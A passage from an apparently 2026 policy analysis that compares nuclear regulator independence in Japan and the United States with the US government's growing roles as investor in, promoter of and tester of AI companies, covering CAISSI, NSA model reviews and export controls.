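Tsuruga 2 is the only reactor the NRA has refused. Its owner applied in November 2015. In July 2024 the NRA concluded that the reactor did not meet the standards because of an active fault beneath it, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*, and it formally refused permission that November. The owner could not fix this problem with upgrades such as extra pumps or a higher sea wall. The refusal is good evidence that the NRA will accept the loss of a large plant, though the nine-year wait was hard on the owner and on anyone planning the electricity supply.

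### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, so the estimate of the strongest likely shaking was central to its application. Chubu told the NRA that it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. But Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees first picked the wave they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average. Outside lawyers found misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

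Chubu disclosed the problem in January 2026. In July the NRA announced that the company had tried to hide data even after the investigation began, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations in September, and the company withdrew its applications. On 1 December, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (Zhang, 2026) cited Japanese reports that the NRA's secretariat had placed the case in the most serious of its four categories and that a penalty was likely by the end of the year.

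The falsification began by about 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), and Chubu did not apply until 2014. The NRA's long reviews therefore cannot have started the fraud. They may have given staff a motive to continue it, since the lawyers found that staff felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart.

The case is mixed evidence about the NRA. The agency had not approved either reactor, so neither restarted on the basis of the false data. But reviewers had been examining the applications for more than a decade, and managers had dismissed warnings from whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021. Independence makes a regulator freer to punish a company that lies, but to catch the lie, the regulator also needs people who can repeat the calculations and employees who feel safe reporting what they know.

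### The case that independent regulators block too much

A regulator responsible only for safety takes the blame for an accident but seldom for a reactor that nobody builds. It therefore has a reason to ask for more precautions even when the benefit is small. Those precautions may harm the public by raising electricity prices or by increasing pollution from the coal and gas plants that run instead. On this view, an agency that is also responsible for electricity supply may make better decisions because it has to weigh these harms against the risk of an accident.

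Critics' most striking figures come from Japan, where no reactors were running within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. In late 2019, only 8 of the original 48 gigawatts were operating, according to *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident*. George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, told the Asia Pacific Initiative that the NRA was "really killing the industry" with expensive demands. His criticism is more credible because he had worked for a separate regulator and was not objecting to independence as such.

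Owners also permanently closed 11 reactors outside the two Fukushima plants between 2015 and 2019. Nine of them had a capacity of 566 megawatts or less, so their owners would have had to recover the cost of any upgrade by selling relatively little electricity. The new standards probably caused some of those closures. Whether they caused too many depends on how dangerous the reactors were, which can't be determined from the number of closures.

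In the United States, the timing makes it hard to blame the separation for the collapse in reactor orders. Power companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only about a dozen from 1975 to 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered from 1974 to 1978. The NRC had hardly begun work when orders collapsed, and it had the AEC's staff and rules. The oil crisis had already slowed the growth in electricity demand, while inflation and high interest rates made expensive plants harder to finance.

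Construction costs per kilowatt had also climbed steeply for reactors begun in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the AEC was still in charge. Walker and Wellock find that public support for nuclear power was declining by the summer of 1971.

The critics may be right that regulation added a great deal to costs but wrong to blame separation. The AEC tightened its own rules on emergency cooling and the environment before 1975, and the NRC added many more after Three Mile Island. Some of the NRC's new rules came while companies were still building plants, and changing a half-built plant can cost far more than changing the design before construction.

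### Why two countries cannot settle the question

Meltdowns are too rare for their frequency to show whether combining the roles made them more likely. Suppose that combining the roles doubled the chance of a meltdown, from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 per reactor per year. A country with 50 reactors would then expect a meltdown about every 100 years instead of every 200, and several lifetimes of data could be too little to detect the difference.

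A more useful study would compare what regulators do when they learn of a danger. It could measure how long each agency took to require a repair, how often it accepted a delay, and whether it published unwelcome findings. It would need to cover many countries that separated the roles at different times, and to allow for differences in regulators' staff, legal powers and recent accidents.

The hardest part of testing this would be finding separations that did not follow a disaster. The United States split its offshore drilling agency, the Minerals Management Service, only after the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, so, as with Fukushima, the effect of the split is hard to distinguish from the effect of the disaster. Japan's 2001 reorganisation may be more useful, because parliament had approved it before the Tokaimura accident. Comparing how inspectors treated fuel plants before and after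 their regulation moved into METI would come closer to isolating the ministry's effect, although the accident happened between the approval and the move.

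## How promotion and ownership returned in both countries

The laws of 1974 and 2012 moved nuclear regulators out of the agencies that promoted nuclear power, but could not stop later governments from giving a regulator new goals, dismissing its members or seeking a financial interest in the companies it regulates. The United States has done all three since 2024. In Japan, the state has controlled TEPCO since 2012, and METI has recovered one of the powers it lost after the Fukushima accident.

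### New instructions for the NRC

In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which both houses of Congress had passed by large majorities to get new reactors built faster. In it, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC announced its new statement in January 2025, under which it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

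The NRC's duty not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily is much weaker than the AEC's duty to promote it. Congress did not tell the NRC to make the industry grow, and it did not change the legal safety standard. It was also addressing a real problem, because a regulator responsible only for safety may demand too much. But it is hard to decide which limits are unnecessary. When reviewers disagree about whether a precaution is worth its cost, a company can now cite the NRC's mission as a reason to leave it out.

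President Trump's orders went further. On 18 February 2025, he required independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. On 23 May, in Executive Order 14300, he told the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety when it licenses reactors. The AEC's commissioners had weighed much the same things when they gave PRDC its permit in 1956.

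The May order also gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and 12 months to decide on one to keep an existing reactor running. To enforce these deadlines, Trump told the NRC to cap the hourly fees it collects from applicants, so a slow review costs the agency money. Congress had set a 25-month limit in the ADVANCE Act, but only for certain applications to build approved designs at existing nuclear sites. According to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026), Trump's deadline led critics to accuse his administration of reducing the NRC's independence.

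The NRC can still refuse a licence within 18 months, and a fixed deadline protects applicants from officials who put off a decision. But a reviewer who finds an unexpected problem in the sixteenth month has to refuse the licence, miss the deadline, or approve the reactor and leave the problem for later. The AEC usually chose the last option when it was in a hurry.

### Hanson's dismissal and the law on removing commissioners

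In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC whose term ran until 2029. The law required the president to have a cause, such as neglect of duty, and Hanson said Trump had given none. The White House replied that the president had the right to remove people within his own executive branch.

A year later the U.S. Supreme Court largely adopted the White House's view in a case about another agency. On 29 June 2026, it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when creating independent commissions. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss the officials who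 use that power for him.

The Court did not rule on the NRC, and the statute still protects its commissioners from removal without cause. But the wording is the same as the Federal Trade Commission's, and the two agencies do similar things. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the powers that the Court considered executive, including issuing binding rules and deciding cases against private parties. The NRC does both when it regulates reactors. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. That argument would be hard to make for the NRC, which was created in 1974.

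In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC as one of the bodies likely to come under the president's control. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026), however, quotes Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, who noted that the ruling did not explicitly end the protections at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. It did not explicitly end them at the NRC either. A dismissed NRC commissioner could still sue, but would probably lose.

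Roberts's main argument was that voters can hold a president, but not a commissioner, accountable for what an agency does. For reactors, this accountability works better for delays than for accidents. Voters notice high electricity prices within a presidential term, while a reactor that the NRC approves too easily may run for decades before anything goes wrong, if anything ever does. Congress gave the commissioners some protection in 1974 partly so that they could make decisions whose benefits nobody would notice.

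Congress could still limit a president's influence in other ways, and the Congressional Research Service suggests requiring more than a simple majority before a commission can act. No more than three of the NRC's five members may come from one party, so a four-vote rule would mean that no party could make a decision without at least one vote from outside it. The rule would also make delay easier, and the commissioners have already delayed many decisions without it.

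### The "rubber stamp" remark and the October 2026 rule

In mid-2025 news reports said that the representative at the NRC from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, had told officials he expected the agency to "rubber stamp" reactor designs that the Energy Department had already approved. Members of Congress and former commissioners protested. The remark mattered mainly because it resembled the president's policy. In another order of 23 May 2025, Trump had told the Energy Department to approve private test reactors under its own authority, aiming to have three running by 4 July 2026. In the order on the NRC, he asked for a faster route to a commercial licence for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had tested.

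In 1974, Congress required ERDA to get NRC licences for its commercial demonstration reactors. But under the newer policy, the department that promotes reactors makes the first safety judgement, before the regulator is involved.

The NRC finished its rule on these designs in October 2026. *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* describes the president's instruction that reviewers look only at risks arising from the new commercial use and not reopen those the other departments have dealt with. The rule is more cautious. A company may cite an earlier approval as evidence that its safety features work, but it must show how that approval satisfies the NRC's own requirements and address any differences in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

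The NRC received 136 comments on its draft. In response, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026), it clarified that applicants must still meet every legal requirement and promised to evaluate their projects independently. On paper, then, the rule does not make approval automatic. Using the test data also makes sense, because running a reactor can reveal the small surprises that worried Harvey Brooks about PRDC's untested breeder.

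How the NRC applies the rule will matter more than its text. Reviewers can repeat the Energy Department's analysis if they doubt it, but they have only 18 months, and the president can probably fire the commissioners they report to for displeasing him. The rule was due to take effect only in late November 2026, so it is too early to know whether reviewers will repeat analyses they doubt.

### How independent the NRC was before

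Adam Stein, who works on nuclear policy at the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, thinks much of the alarm rests on a misunderstanding. In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, he argues that presidents and Congress have always influenced the NRC and that Congress intended them to. Presidents choose the commissioners and approve the budget. They have picked people to make rules stricter or looser, and to stop a planned waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

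Stein also shows that protection from dismissal did not make the commissioners efficient. From 2019 they took an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, although their own procedures allowed 18 to 60 days. They finished a fifth of the votes on time. Some commissioners withheld their votes to block proposals they disliked. No president tried to remove a commissioner for neglect of duty.

Stein is right about the history, but choosing a commissioner gives a president less control than being able to dismiss one. Before 2025, a commissioner could disappoint the president and keep the job. Stein considers it critical that no administration can push through a project whose safety review is unfinished or unfavourable. He wrote before the *Slaughter* ruling made it much easier for a president to press commissioners to approve such a project.

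Stein puts more trust in the checks inside the agency. The staff reviews each application, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) gives its own advice in public, and only the commissioners can issue a licence. These checks are valuable, and Anderson had to bargain hard in 1957 to get one of them. But in the May 2025 order Trump also told the NRC to reduce the ACRS's staff and functions to the legal minimum. Stein cites the same order's instruction to maintain the country's reputation for nuclear safety as a point in its favour.

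Ho Nieh, a former senior NRC official whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, says that the agency has not compromised on safety. He argues that it should not isolate itself from "the needs and interests of the country" (Acharya 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). Kazuto Suzuki made a similar-sounding complaint about Japan's NRA, but he wanted the regulator to learn more from the companies about how their plants work, while Nieh was talking about agreeing with the government on how fast to license reactors. The NRC's decisions, such as the construction permit it gave in March 2026 to TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, are a better answer to its critics than Nieh's argument. A fast approval is not evidence of a bad review, but the NRC will have to refuse some applications or impose costly conditions to show that it is still willing to disappoint the administration.

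The rules may matter more than any one licence because, as Stein points out, the NRC cannot withhold a licence from a reactor that meets its requirements. In September 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior minority-party members of the two subcommittees that fund the NRC, asked Nieh about the scale of the changes. In their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, they counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, and 71 guidance documents. They supported efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had studied the combined effect of the changes.

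Murray and Kaptur were most concerned about radiation. In July the NRC had proposed to drop the requirement that companies keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits, and to replace it with fixed thresholds. It also proposed to let companies average workers' doses over several years and, in some circumstances, ask for higher limits for the public. The AEC used a principle closely related to the old requirement in 1971, when it cut permitted releases about a hundredfold. A reasonable objection to the requirement is that companies can spend a great deal to avoid doses that may do almost no harm. Murray and Kaptur asked for the scientific basis for the changes and any objections from NRC staff. They also asked what results would make the agency restore a rule it had removed, which is a good question for any regulator that is loosening its rules quickly.

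### The government's interest in Westinghouse

On 28 October 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to help sell reactors in return for a possible share of the profits. Its partners were the Canadian uranium company Cameco and the investment firm Brookfield, which together own the American reactor builder Westinghouse. Cameco called the agreement a binding term sheet, meaning it holds even if the parties never sign the fuller contracts they plan.

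The government agreed to arrange finance for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors in the United States and to "facilitate the permitting and approvals". In return, it can receive 20 per cent of the cash Westinghouse pays its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion. If payouts totalled $27.5 billion, the government would get $2 billion.

The government will gain this interest only once it makes a final investment decision and signs definitive agreements to complete at least $80 billion of reactors. If that happens by January 2029 and Westinghouse looks likely to be worth $30 billion or more on the stock market, the government can require the owners to list the company. The interest would then become a warrant to buy shares equal to 20 per cent of the company's public value above $17.5 billion. At a value of $30 billion, that would be $2.5 billion of shares, or about 8 per cent of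 the company, so it is misleading to describe the agreement simply as a 20 per cent stake.

At first nobody could explain where the $80 billion would come from. Latitude Media reported that it seemed to depend on investment that Japan had promised in a trade deal, and that a senior Energy Department official thought the government might own the reactors outright. The government has since taken several steps:

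- In June 2026 the Energy Department conditionally offered $17.5 billion in loans to buy slow-to-make parts for up to ten of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). The sum happens to match the threshold for profit-sharing.
- At the end of September the Commerce Department announced a $120 billion framework with South Korea for six AP1000s and two Korean reactors, as World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) reported.

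If the eight reactors each cost about the same, the six from Westinghouse would cost $90 billion, enough to meet the condition. But the framework is not binding, and the two governments were still negotiating over the money in October, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S* (2026). None of these steps is a final investment decision, so the interest does not appear to have vested. Westinghouse has meanwhile begun preparing to sell shares before the government has required it. It submitted a confidential draft registration in July, according to World Nuclear News' *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse* (2026).

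Gregory Jaczko, a former NRC chairman, objected to the agreement within days. In Insurance Journal's *Deal for Nuclear Reactors Raises Safety Concerns* (2025), he warned of another Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima and said all three had "causes tied to insufficient regulatory independence". The White House answered that the regulatory system "remains the same" and that the deal contained nothing about regulatory changes.

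Jaczko's history is too simple, because Three Mile Island happened four years after the United States separated its regulator. The White House's reply is narrowly correct, since the term sheet changes no safety rule. But the government promised to help with approvals, and Cameco's chief executive said the deal gave the government the right incentives to provide "financial, regulatory, policy and diplomatic support". The company evidently expected some regulatory benefit, even if only faster decisions.

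The design gives less cause for worry than PRDC's did. The NRC has already approved the AP1000, and two are running at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, also rightly said that good regulation need not be slow. The harder cases would come later, if a fault appeared in an operating AP1000 and was expensive to fix in ten others, or if a rival company wanted a licence for a competing design. The government would then have money at stake in the regulator's decision.

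The law firm Hogan Lovells welcomed the deal in *U.S. Government announces game changing nuclear partnership with Westinghouse, Brookfield, and Cameco*, but noted that it makes the government both a commercial partner and a regulator, and recommended strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. The arrangement is better than the AEC's in one respect, because the Commerce Department holds the interest and the NRC issues the licences. But the president now directs the Commerce Department and can probably dismiss the heads of the NRC, so the White House can control both roles, much as NISA and METI's energy agency had separate offices under one minister. The January 2029 deadline for the share-listing right also falls at the end of Trump's term, which gives his administration a reason to want the reactors approved soon.

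### Why the Japanese state needs TEPCO's reactors

The Japanese government's ownership of TEPCO, a nuclear company, was an unplanned result of the Fukushima disaster. TEPCO could not pay everyone the disaster had harmed, and its failure would have put both the compensation and Tokyo's electricity supply at risk. In July 2012 a state-backed compensation fund paid 1 trillion yen for shares carrying just over half of TEPCO's votes. The fund advances the money for compensation, and TEPCO and the other power companies repay it over decades.

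In December 2023 the Japanese government put the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at 23.4 trillion yen, including compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant. TEPCO is supposed to find about 500 billion yen a year towards its share, and has estimated that each large reactor it restarts would add roughly 100 billion yen to its annual profit. The government also plans to recover about 4 trillion yen of decontamination costs by selling its TEPCO shares, but the sale will only raise that much if the share price rises a lot.

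The state therefore has a stronger financial reason to want reactors running than it had before the accident. This pressure is most direct at METI, whose minister sets energy policy and also helps approve TEPCO's business plans. The motive is respectable, since much of the money goes to people who lost their homes. It is also harder to resist for that reason, because keeping a TEPCO reactor shut holds up a source of income for the victims.

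### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa as a test

TEPCO's only realistic source of that income is Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant on the Sea of Japan coast that is the largest in the world by capacity. The NRA approved the designs of units 6 and 7 in December 2017. In September 2020 an employee entered the central control room with a colleague's identity card. TEPCO had also left faulty intruder detectors without proper substitutes at several places on the site.

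In April 2021 the NRA prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. It lifted the ban on 27 December 2023, after carrying out many extra inspections and reassessing whether TEPCO was fit to run reactors. The regulator had thus stopped a state-controlled company from using its most valuable asset for more than two and a half years. NISA never did anything comparable on its own initiative. The case is good evidence that organisational separation can still work under public ownership.

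This case is weaker evidence than it looks. The ban may have made little difference to TEPCO, because the governor of Niigata, the local prefecture, had not consented to a restart either. The NRA was also slow to act. TEPCO told the NRA's staff about the identity card within a day or so, but the staff did not tell the commissioners until January 2021. By then the commissioners had approved new safety rules for the plant that were meant to show TEPCO could be trusted to run it.

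After the NRA lifted the ban, the main obstacle was local consent. METI's minister asked the governor to consent in March 2024, the government offered to pay for better evacuation roads, and TEPCO promised the prefecture 100 billion yen. The governor agreed in November 2025. TEPCO started unit 6 on 21 January 2026, its first restart of a reactor since the Fukushima accident. Almost immediately, it shut the reactor down because of an alarm in the control-rod equipment. It restarted the reactor in February and began commercial operation in April.

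Unit 7 has been approved but is still idle, because TEPCO missed the NRA's October 2025 deadline for the separate facility that would control the reactor after an aircraft attack. The NRA had refused to extend such deadlines for other companies, and it did not extend TEPCO's either, even though an extension could have helped the Japanese government collect 100 billion yen a year.

### How METI recovered control of reactor lifetimes

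A change in who decided how long reactors could run weakened the NRA more than ownership did. By 2022 the limit the NRA enforced, 40 years or 60 with an extension, had become a problem for energy policy because many reactors had been switched off for a decade of that time. In August, as fuel prices rose after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked officials to find ways to run reactors longer.

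METI's energy agency had started talking to the NRA's staff even earlier. They met privately seven times between July and September, before the NRA's commissioners first discussed the subject in public in October. The officials kept no minutes. The meetings came to light in December, when the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Tokyo group that opposes nuclear power, released a leaked document. The three highest-ranking officials on the NRA's staff at the time had begun their careers at METI or its predecessor. The no-return rule could not prevent these appointments, since it only restricts where officials go after the NRA.

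The NRA said that its staff had only learned what METI was planning and had not negotiated the safety rules. That may be true, since two agencies changing related laws need to talk. But the NRA already met companies in public to avoid suspicion, and its staff had not done the same with METI, the ministry most likely to press for weaker rules. The NRA later decided to record and publish such meetings.

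On 13 February 2023 the commissioners approved the new arrangement by four votes to one. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against it because he saw no new scientific reason for the change and did not think it made reactors safer. He also pointed out that if time spent under review does not count towards the limit, the longer the NRA takes to review a doubtful reactor, the older that reactor can be when it closes. Some who voted in favour complained that they had been rushed to meet the government's timetable for the bill.

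Parliament passed the law in May. It keeps the nominal 60-year limit but lets owners add time a reactor spent shut because of safety reviews, court orders and similar causes. A reactor shut for ten years for such reasons could run until about 70 years after it started. METI's minister now grants the extensions under the electricity law. The NRA must separately approve a plan for managing each ageing reactor after 30 years of operation, and at least every ten years after that.

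The NRA had a principled reason to give up the 40-year limit. In 2020 it had already concluded that how long the country should use a reactor was a policy question, and that its own job was to judge whether the reactor was safe at any given age. Reactors do not suddenly become dangerous at 40, and the NRA can still refuse to let an unsafe one run. But a fixed limit had the practical advantage of not depending on the regulator's courage or skill. Without it, the NRA must find something wrong with a profitable old reactor, and insist on it, to close the reactor on safety grounds.

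### Staff on loan from the industry

The NRA also takes staff on loan from private companies, including some that it regulates. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) found them in the licensing departments and regional offices as well as in research. It reported that their number had grown significantly since 2012, though they were not a large part of the NRA's 1,064 staff in 2025.

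Government rules forbid people on loan from companies to do work connected with the company that sent them or to hold a post in which they might approve its applications. This prevents the most obvious abuse, but an engineer from a reactor builder can still review one of the builder's customers, or learn how the NRA's reviewers think and take that knowledge back to the builder. People on loan expect to return to their employers, and they do, because the no-return rule covers government bodies that promote nuclear power but not private companies.

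The NRA has good reason to want these people. The IAEA found in 2016 that the NRA was short of experts, and NISA had suffered badly from relying on companies to explain their own technology. Borrowed engineers can reduce that dependence if they teach the permanent staff. If they do the difficult technical work themselves and then leave, the NRA will depend on the companies as NISA did, except that the companies' experts now work in its own offices.

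## Where governments now fund, own and test AI companies

Governments are backing AI companies by choice, whereas Japan's government took control of TEPCO because of a disaster. AI is *state-backed* when a government funds its development, owns part of it or promotes it as national policy. The US Commerce Department, which also signed the Westinghouse agreement, does much of this work. It owns part of a chipmaker, helps AI companies sell abroad, decides which of those sales to forbid and includes the centre that tests new models.

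### The Commerce Department as investor, seller and regulator

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel, the only American company that can manufacture advanced chips. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the investment at $8.9 billion and describes it as in effect a grant turned into shares. Congress had authorised the grant in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

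These terms limit the government's control over Intel, but the government still gains when the share price rises. In July 2026 Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that the shares had risen nearly 400 per cent since the purchase, which would be a gain of about $35 billion. By late September President Trump was putting the gain at about $60 billion.

The department also promotes exports. In July 2025 Trump ordered it to create a programme for selling complete American AI packages abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can grant or refuse licences to export advanced chips. The programme and the bureau both report to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, so export promotion and export control are separated only within the department.

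The US government allows the chip designers Nvidia and AMD to make certain sales to China in exchange for part of the revenue, though it owns no shares in either company. It therefore earns money from these exports only if it approves them. CSIS points to a related conflict at Intel, where the government has invested in the company while regulating exports for the whole industry.

### A testing centre that cannot refuse a model

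Under President Biden, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed the institute twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

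CAISI evaluates the capabilities and safety of advanced models, but it cannot demand a model or forbid its release, so it depends on agreements with developers. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after their release. These agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish the results.

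Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

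The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, then also became its acting director. Other staff have left too. With the head of NIST in charge, CAISSI is at most a separate unit within NIST, though ABC News calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department.

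CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. CAISI has no power to refuse a model but can still warn the public, so publication matters more for it than for a regulator that grants licences.

CAISSI has since moved away from the Commerce Department and closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News, critics fear that officials will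 now soften findings to suit the industry, while others hope that the centre will gain influence and perhaps money.

The same month, Trump assigned Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the US lead in AI. Clayton already oversees the intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which plays a large part in deciding which models the government examines.

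### Who can stop a release

Trump gave the NSA that part on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. In April Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos with exceptional hacking abilities, and the order dealt mainly with this kind of danger. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
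2. The NSA's director decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and helps to choose those partners.

The departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security lead the work, and the commerce secretary has only a consulting role, through NIST. Companies take part voluntarily. The order expressly does not authorise requiring a government licence or permit before a model is released. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, officials define the category too narrowly or 30 days is too short.

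The NSA also has a reason to want powerful models. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models widely available to their staff. These agencies are potential customers for the models they help to assess, though a customer may have good reason to test a product carefully.

The government soon imposed compulsory controls alongside the voluntary system. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere, including inside the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos, to the public days earlier. According to a report on ifeng.com, based on a letter that Bloomberg obtained, Lutnick required a separate application for each case and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited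 a law on exports of civilian technology that rival countries' armed forces might use for intelligence.

Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. A company with users around the world cannot easily check each one's nationality, so the limit on foreign access worked as a ban. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the directive did not specify the security concerns. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business the company had shown "recklessness" in its response to concerns about Fable 5. The department lifted the restrictions around the end of June.

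OpenAI had planned a general launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners, at the government's request rather than under an order. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the models for wide release.

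*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a research group close to the Democratic Party, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. OpenAI knew what had just happened to Anthropic, so its consent is poor evidence that it felt free to refuse. But a licensing system normally has published standards, a decision the applicant can read and a way to appeal. The government showed in the summer of 2026 that it could delay two companies' models, which is less than a settled power to license every company's models.

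Such a power would also be hard to defend in court. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that compulsory licensing would need authority from an existing or new law, and the June order cited no such law. Export controls have a legal basis, but they are meant to restrict foreigners' access, so they would be an awkward way to stop a model that was dangerous mainly when used by Americans.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles give one critic's view, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* independently confirms that the framework was kept secret. In September, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing"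 under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would check that they complied.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

The US government already owns shares in Intel. By October 2026 it had also discussed owning part of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, but had not completed a deal. One idea is a negotiated stake that shares the profits, and the other is a compulsory stake that also gives the government a say in how the companies operate.

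In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give the public a share in the industry's growth. Tech Times reported in *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) that Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named three of them. He spoke of "partnerships", and later that month argued that a stake would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

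In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 per cent of the company. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the talks were very preliminary and that OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes. Households might receive their share through government-backed investment accounts. OpenAI made the offer while waiting for the government to decide when it could release its most powerful models widely. If the government accepted, it would own part of a company whose releases it was reviewing, though there is no evidence that the offer influenced the decision on GPT-5.6 a few days later.

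Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). When TIME asked Trump in late September why the government did not take shares in the AI developers as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." In the same interview, he ruled out nationalising them and repeated his opposition to AI regulation (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

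Congress would probably have to act before the government could take shares in an AI company, even if the company and the president both agreed. The CHIPS Act authorized the Intel deal, but it does not clearly cover AI developers. American Action Forum's *AI*, an analysis critical of government ownership, says Congress would have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to invest or sell them and what to do with the proceeds.

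Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much larger plan, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Congress has not enacted. The leading developers would pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in their own stock, and the fund could make direct payments to the public. The government would receive voting shares and board seats, which Sanders wants it to use to "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Its voting power would be close to what Japan's government has over TEPCO, and officials would have a way to stop a release from inside the company, without a safety regulator.

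### Britain, the European Union and Japan

Other governments also promote and test AI under one roof, but they differ in what the testers can do with the results.

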